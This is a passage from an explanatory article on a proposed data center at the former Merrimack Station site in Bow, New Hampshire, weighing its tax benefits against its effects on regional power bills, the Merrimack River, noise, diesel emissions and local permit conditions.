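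A data center could make Bow rely on one property more than it has in years. In 2015, when the town was still in court with PSNH, all the utility property in Bow made up about 18% of its tax base. By 2025 the share was about 9%. A data center assessed at $500 million would make up 20% by itself, and one assessed at $1 billion would make up a third. Both shares are far below the 70% of tax revenue that the coal plant once provided, but either would be large enough to cause trouble if the data center's value collapsed.

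A town that loses a large taxpayer is not always worse off than if it had never had one. If a $500 million data center closed and town spending had not changed, Jobel's bill would rise by about $1,900 a year, back to what he would have paid without it, and he would keep the savings from earlier years. The lasting harm would come from refunds or from spending that the town couldn't easily cut.

Both risks are real in Bow. The town has already had to pay large refunds, and the low tax rate of the coal years set off a boom in house building. New houses bring children, and the town must pay for their schooling even if the big taxpayer leaves. Voters could reduce the risk by putting the revenue into one-time projects or savings, but they would have to choose this every March, when they would be tempted to spend more or cut taxes further.

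Supporters of a data center can reply that a weak tax base also harms a town. The value of Bow's non-utility property rose from $893 million in 2015 to $1.81 billion in 2025, so the town's tax base isn't declining. But much of that increase came from higher property prices, which don't help homeowners as a group.

Rising school costs add to homeowners' tax bills. The local school part of the rate was $11.98 in 2024, according to the Town of Bow's *Bow Property Tax Rates* (2024), and rose to $12.58 the next year. That added $330 to the tax on a $550,000 home, though decreases in the other parts of the rate offset more than half of it. A $70 million building would save the same household about $320, so even a small data center could offset one such increase. If Bow turns down large taxpayers, its homeowners and existing businesses will have to cover these increases.

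Wormald acknowledges a "very real need to bolster the tax base," but warns that a town can come to regret a taxpayer it once welcomed. He points to Merrimack, farther down the river, where many residents blame the Saint-Gobain plastics factory for contaminating their drinking water. This danger differs from a falling assessment because the factory could keep paying its taxes and still leave the town worse off.

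Several smaller businesses would be safer than one data center, since they are unlikely to all close or sue in the same year. But town manager David Stack doesn't expect many more projects like the distribution centers, so the town may not be able to attract ten $50 million projects instead of one $500 million project.

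## What would a data center do to power bills, the river and the neighbours?

Some of the harms opponents fear would be local, but a rise in power prices would affect all of New England. The effect on prices depends mostly on the project's size, and the local harms depend heavily on its design, which nobody has published.

### How much electricity it would use

Data centers run day and night, though seldom at full load. If the 350-megawatt project in the grid study averaged 80% of its maximum, or 280 megawatts, it would use about 2.45 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 2.45 million megawatt-hours, a year. The table also shows the 200-megawatt project that Donald Kreis, the state's consumer advocate, described.

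| | 350 MW project | 200 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly use at 80% of full load | 2.45 TWh | 1.40 TWh |
| Compared with New Hampshire's electricity sales in 2024 (10.9 TWh) | 22% | 13% |
| Compared with New England's use in 2025 (117.7 TWh) | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The state total comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New Hampshire Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), and the regional total comes from ISO New England's *Key Grid and Market Stats*.

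Either project would be enormous for New Hampshire. The state's electricity sales grew only 2% between 2020 and 2024, according to NH Business Review's *Power tripped*, and the larger project alone would add more than ten times that much.

The larger project's electricity demand would be noticeable but not extraordinary for New England. In *ISO New England Regional Update*, a talk at an energy conference in Concord, Johnson (2026) said the region's demand should grow by about 9% by 2035. The project would equal roughly two years of that expected growth. According to the American Public Power Association, electric vehicles will add about 7.1 TWh in 2035, and electric heating slightly more.

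The regional comparison matters more for bills because the six states share one wholesale market. New Hampshire's power plants generated 16.9 TWh in 2024, about 55% more than the state's customers bought, and would still have produced a surplus with a data center in Bow. This contradicts one of Governor Ayotte's objections, reported by WSHU, that the state lacks the energy supply for such a facility. But customers in neighboring states already use the surplus, so if a data center took part of it, other plants would have to run more.

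Grid planners also expect large projects to use less power than their developers request. ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026) lists two large proposals under formal study, with a combined maximum load of 285 megawatts. At 80% of full load, they would use about 2 TWh a year, but the forecast for 2030 to 2035 includes about 0.8 TWh a year, partly because some proposals are speculative. With the same discount, the forecast would include about 1 TWh a year for the Bow project.

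### How a large user can raise other people's bills

A data center would raise power bills most directly through the price of energy. ISO New England generally accepts power plants' offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough electricity, and the last offer it needs sets the price for all of them. Extra demand brings more expensive plants into use, so everyone pays more.

Gas plants generated 51% of New England's electricity in 2025. In cold weather they compete with home heating for the limited gas that pipelines can carry, and prices can jump. A data center that runs through January nights would add demand when gas supplies are tightest.

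New England's average day-ahead electricity price in 2025 was $71.81 per megawatt-hour, according to market monitor figures in Marcellus Drilling News' *New England Electric Prices 48% Higher in 2025 from Lack of Pipes* (2026). If each 1% of extra demand raised that price by 1%, the larger project would add about $1.50 per megawatt-hour. A home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a year, and New England as a whole about $175 million more. If each 1% of extra demand raised the price by 3%, the home would pay about $32 more a year. These are rough estimates because both percentages are assumptions, and the true effect could fall outside this range.

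Fuel prices can affect electricity prices far more than data center demand does. New England's day-ahead electricity price rose 73% in 2025, when gas prices more than doubled and data centers added very little demand. Marcellus Drilling News, which covers the gas industry, blames a lack of pipelines, but the market monitor also pointed to tighter supply and changes in market design.

Capacity payments, which kept Merrimack Station open in its last years, are the second part of the bill. A large new user increases the amount of capacity the region has to buy, which can raise the price of all of it. If New England paid for all of its roughly 28,900 megawatts of generating capability, each extra dollar per kilowatt per month would cost customers about $350 million a year. The increase in capacity costs could easily exceed the effect on energy prices, but the capacity price might barely move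 if the region had plenty of spare plants.

Transmission is the third part of the bill. ISO New England told federal regulators in November 2025 that users of the regional network pay according to their share of demand during the monthly peak. If Eversource built new lines for a data center and added their cost to the shared total, other customers would pay part of it.

The grid operator wants large users to pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and its existing rules for regional network service already work that way. Eversource also expects developers to pay for their own connections. But in June 2026 federal regulators ordered the grid operator and the transmission companies to show that their rules do enough to prevent cost shifting, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026). Fairly dividing the cost of a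 stronger line that also helps other towns is harder than billing one customer for a substation built for it.

### How it can lower them

A transmission line costs about the same to maintain whether people use it heavily or lightly. A large new customer that pays its share therefore leaves less for everyone else to pay, as long as it doesn't make the utility build much more.

*2026 CELT Overview* (Vu and Schlichting, 2026) forecasts a summer peak of 25,228 megawatts for 2026. A data center that added 280 megawatts to that peak would take on about 1.1% of the shared transmission costs, or $11 million of every $1 billion. New England's shared transmission would have to cost about $16 billion a year for that share to offset the $175 million increase in the energy example. That is more than the region's $15 billion wholesale electricity bill in 2025, so the saving would probably be smaller than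 the extra energy cost.

The data center might also pay less than its full share. Because the charge depends on demand at the monthly peak, an operator could reduce its bill by using less power during those hours. That would help the grid but leave more of the fixed costs with other customers. A data center connected directly to the 115-kilovolt line would also hardly use the poles and wires that serve homes, so it might contribute little to their cost.

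New England used 136.4 TWh of electricity in 2005, nearly 19 TWh more than in 2025, so the grid has carried more before. In its *Informational Report*, filed in July 2026, the grid operator ISO New England called the transmission system "robust" and "largely uncongested." But spare room on the lines doesn't guarantee cheap power, because many of the plants that supplied the old demand, including Merrimack Station, have closed.

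Ayotte's claim that a data center would raise energy prices is therefore probably right. *Rates and Rights* (2026), an opinion article in the Concord Monitor, says Eversource's chief executive, Joe Nolan, has voiced the same concern. Nolan's view is some evidence for the claim because companies that deliver electricity normally benefit from large new customers. But Ayotte gave no figure in WSHU's account, so the increase could be a dollar a month or much more.

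A $500 million data center might save Ronald Jobel about $1,900 in taxes, so even $32 a year would be small by comparison. A family in Pembroke would pay the $32 without getting a tax cut.

### Rules that would limit the effect on bills

ISO New England wants to change the rules for connecting large power users to the grid before many of them arrive. It filed its proposal with federal regulators on 13 November, three weeks before the hearing in Bow. The rules would cover sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts that connect at more than 60 kilovolts, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). They would apply to either version of the Bow project if it used the plant's 115-kilovolt connection.

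A developer who wanted guaranteed, or "firm," service would have to wait for all the grid upgrades and provide new capacity to match its demand. Until then, it could take interim service for up to seven years, or longer if the upgrades took longer. It could also choose non-firm service. Interim and non-firm customers would have to cut some or all of their demand when the local price rose above $250 per megawatt-hour, which now happens about 88 hours a year.

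The operator would also exclude interim and non-firm users when it calculates how much capacity the region has to buy. This could remove most of the risk that a data center would raise capacity prices. The July filing's reason for the exclusion is that data centers take much less time to build than power plants, so high prices might not bring new plants in time.

The effect on energy prices would be harder to prevent. In July, ISO New England described a duty to bring new generation, but its page on the November filing, *Large Loads Integration Key Project*, refers to new capacity. A battery can provide capacity for a few hours at the peak, but it doesn't produce the 2.45 TWh that a data center would use over a year. Unless the new capacity also generates a lot of energy, other customers would still face higher energy prices. ISO New England plans to file the detailed rules in 2027.

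These rules might also discourage a developer. On the morning of the Bow hearing, *ISO-NE aims at market reforms that enable power plant investment* (Howland, 2026) quoted Andrew Gilbert of the investment firm Energy Capital Partners calling New England "a really tough place" to invest. Gilbert thought new gas plants were unlikely there. September's list of proposed power plants supports his view, since it is almost entirely batteries, wind and solar.

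### Why a pause in Bow would do little for Bow's bills

Energy prices in Bow would rise by about the same amount if the developer built the same project in Massachusetts or Connecticut. Prices differ somewhat from place to place when power lines are congested, but New England's lines are mostly uncongested.

ISO New England's forecast includes a possible data center in the Boston area with a development timeline through 2027, according to New Project Media's *ISO-NE debut large-load forecast shows dearth of data center projects*. Voters in Bow have no say in that project, and the grid operator has no control over where anyone builds.

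A pause in Bow would keep bills down only if the developer decided not to build anywhere in New England. That could happen, especially if many towns adopted bans, but a resident worried mainly about electricity costs has more to gain from the regional rules or from a state law such as the Democrats' planned bill on large data centers. A town ordinance works much better for problems that stay near the site.

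### Building a power plant on the site

A developer could try to avoid relying on the grid by generating power in Bow. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, so supplying an average of 280 megawatts would take about 47,000 million Btu a day. At the average gas price in 2025, the fuel alone would cost about $108 million a year.

It would also have to get that much gas in winter. Bow already has gas pipes, but a pipe that serves homes and businesses may not carry enough gas for a power plant too. The owner might need a larger pipeline, a contract that guaranteed delivery in cold weather, or tanks of oil for days when gas ran short. Wormald wrote that New Hampshire's gas infrastructure could make converting Merrimack Station "a particularly tall order."

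The plant would emit about 900,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 42% of what all New Hampshire's power plants emitted in 2024. Buying power from the grid instead would not avoid all of these emissions, because gas plants elsewhere would probably supply much of the extra electricity, but it would keep the plant's other pollution away from Bow.

Other power sources on the site would fall far short. The roughly 100 megawatts of solar panels that Granite Shore Power once planned might produce 0.13 TWh a year, about 5% of what the larger data center would use. The two kerosene turbines total 43 megawatts, and Brooks notes that such units ideally run for only an hour or two at a time. The coal units were big enough, but Granite Shore Power agreed to stop burning coal there by 2028.

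Under the November proposal, a data center with its own power plant would still count as a large load, because large users could not subtract on-site generation from their demand. The owner would have less reason to build a plant just to avoid grid charges, though the plant might satisfy the requirement to bring new capacity. In New Hampshire, a state committee generally decides whether to approve power plants above 30 megawatts, so Bow's planning board might not decide on the most polluting part of the project.

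### Cooling and the Merrimack River

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A project averaging 280 megawatts would have to get rid of about 280 megawatts of heat, and its effect on the river would depend on how it did so.

With evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat as it evaporates, usually in a cooling tower. If all the heat left this way, about 2.6 million gallons a day would evaporate, based on the physics of evaporation, or about 1.5 million for the 200-megawatt project. A real center might evaporate less in cold weather, when outside air does some of the cooling, but it would need extra water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

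Bow's residents use about 660,000 gallons of water a day at home, assuming 80 gallons each. Evaporative cooling for the larger project could use about four times that much. That would be a serious problem if the water came from wells or a public supply.

The river could supply it much more easily. Evaporation would take about 4 cubic feet per second, while the Merrimack near Bow usually carries thousands and still carries hundreds in a drought. That is less than 1% of the flow except when the river is very low. People downstream, such as Jane Frink in Hooksett, would have more reason to ask about the leftover water, which contains concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals.

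Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid past the servers. If fans then release the heat into the air, the system needs very little water after the first fill. But some systems cool the sealed loop with a second one that evaporates water, so a developer's promise of "closed-loop cooling" doesn't guarantee low water use. The planning board should ask how the heat leaves the building.

A third possibility is to run river water past the equipment once and return it warmer, much as the coal plant did. This evaporates less water on site but heats the river. 280 megawatts of heat would warm the whole river by less than 1 degree Fahrenheit at a flow of 5,000 cubic feet per second, but by about 7 degrees at a drought flow of 600 cubic feet per second, enough to harm fish.

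At full output, Merrimack Station probably sent around 700 megawatts of heat into the river, because coal plants turn only about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity. A data center that used the river for cooling would add less heat than the plant did in its busiest decades. But the plant never ran above 8% of its capacity in its last six years, which implies an average of less than 60 megawatts of heat. The data center would add about five times that much.

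### Noise

Cooling fans make most of the everyday noise, and they run all night. Jake Fortes, who lives beside the data center in Lowell, compared its constant rumble to an idling jet. "You feel like it's part of you," he told WBUR. Joe Balas, who runs a nearby office furniture company, supported the data center's expansion and credited the owner with clearing run-down buildings and planting greenery. Both accounts may be accurate, but noise at night affects residents more than nearby businesses.

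WBUR gave no decibel readings, and a reading in Lowell would be little help in predicting the noise from a different building in Bow. In open space, noise from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Assuming a center produced 60 decibels at 500 feet, about as loud as conversation, it would produce about 40 at a mile, closer to a quiet library. Large banks of fans don't behave exactly like a single source, and low hums carry farther than this rule suggests, especially over open water.

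Beth Hamilton-Karas, just over a mile away in Pembroke, might therefore hear a faint hum on a still night, but probably not the rumble that Fortes describes. The noise could be much worse for people living closer. The site gives a designer more room than Lowell did. If its 343 acres formed a square, a building in the middle would be about 1,900 feet from each edge. But the property lies along the river, and the builder might prefer a spot near the grid connection.

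Bow would need to write a noise limit more carefully than the original Senate Bill 439, whose cap was 5% above the background level. That could mean 5% more sound energy, which is only 0.2 decibels and inaudible, or 5% of the decibel reading, which is 2 decibels when the background is 40. A limit in decibels, with a lower one at night and a separate one for low-frequency sound, would be much easier to enforce. The town should also have someone measure the noise on the Pembroke side of the river.

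### Backup generators and air pollution

Data centers keep generators, usually diesel, for power failures. Backing up all 350 megawatts would take more than 100 generators of 3 megawatts each. They would sit idle most of the time, but the owner would have to test them regularly, and diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides that harm the lungs.

Harvard researchers projected that a Virginia data center that complied with state air rules could still cause up to $99 million a year in health damage to local residents, according to WBUR, which didn't explain which equipment caused the pollution. The damage would depend heavily on how many people lived downwind and how often the engines ran. The projection shows that meeting state limits doesn't guarantee harmless air, but it doesn't predict the damage in Bow.

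The rules meant to protect electricity customers could make this problem worse. If a data center had to cut its grid use during the 88 or so most expensive hours of the year, it could slow its computers, draw on batteries or switch on the diesels. Running the diesels could reduce power costs across New England, but it would pollute the air in Bow and Pembroke. Federal rules restrict how long emergency engines may run outside an emergency, but an owner could install engines with permits for longer use.

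### Limits the planning board could set

The board could address most local harms through conditions on a site plan or permit, if the zoning ordinance gave it clear standards to apply. It could cap daily water use or rule out evaporative cooling. For backup generators, it could limit testing to weekday afternoons, require cleaner engines or batteries, and forbid the owner to run diesels just because power was expensive. State and federal regulators would still decide on air permits and discharges to the river.

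The board would have to consider these limits together, because a developer could meet one by making another problem worse. A ban on evaporative cooling would save water, but the owner would need more fans and electricity, so the center might be louder. A strict noise limit might push the owner toward water cooling or a heavier enclosure.

It should also set limits for the finished project. In Lowell, state officials approved more diesel generators as the data center grew. Fortes's group, working with a Yale law clinic, is challenging those approvals and accuses the company of making its emissions look lower than they were. Bow could avoid part of a similar dispute by requiring noise and pollution estimates for every building and generator the site might eventually have, and by making the owner apply again before exceeding them.

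To address Lyn Lull's distrust of how an owner would behave after approval, the town would have to enforce its conditions. It would need continuous noise and water measurements, paid for by the owner and available to residents, and penalties large enough to matter to a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in equipment. It could also approve the project in stages and refuse the next stage if the owner broke the rules during the first.
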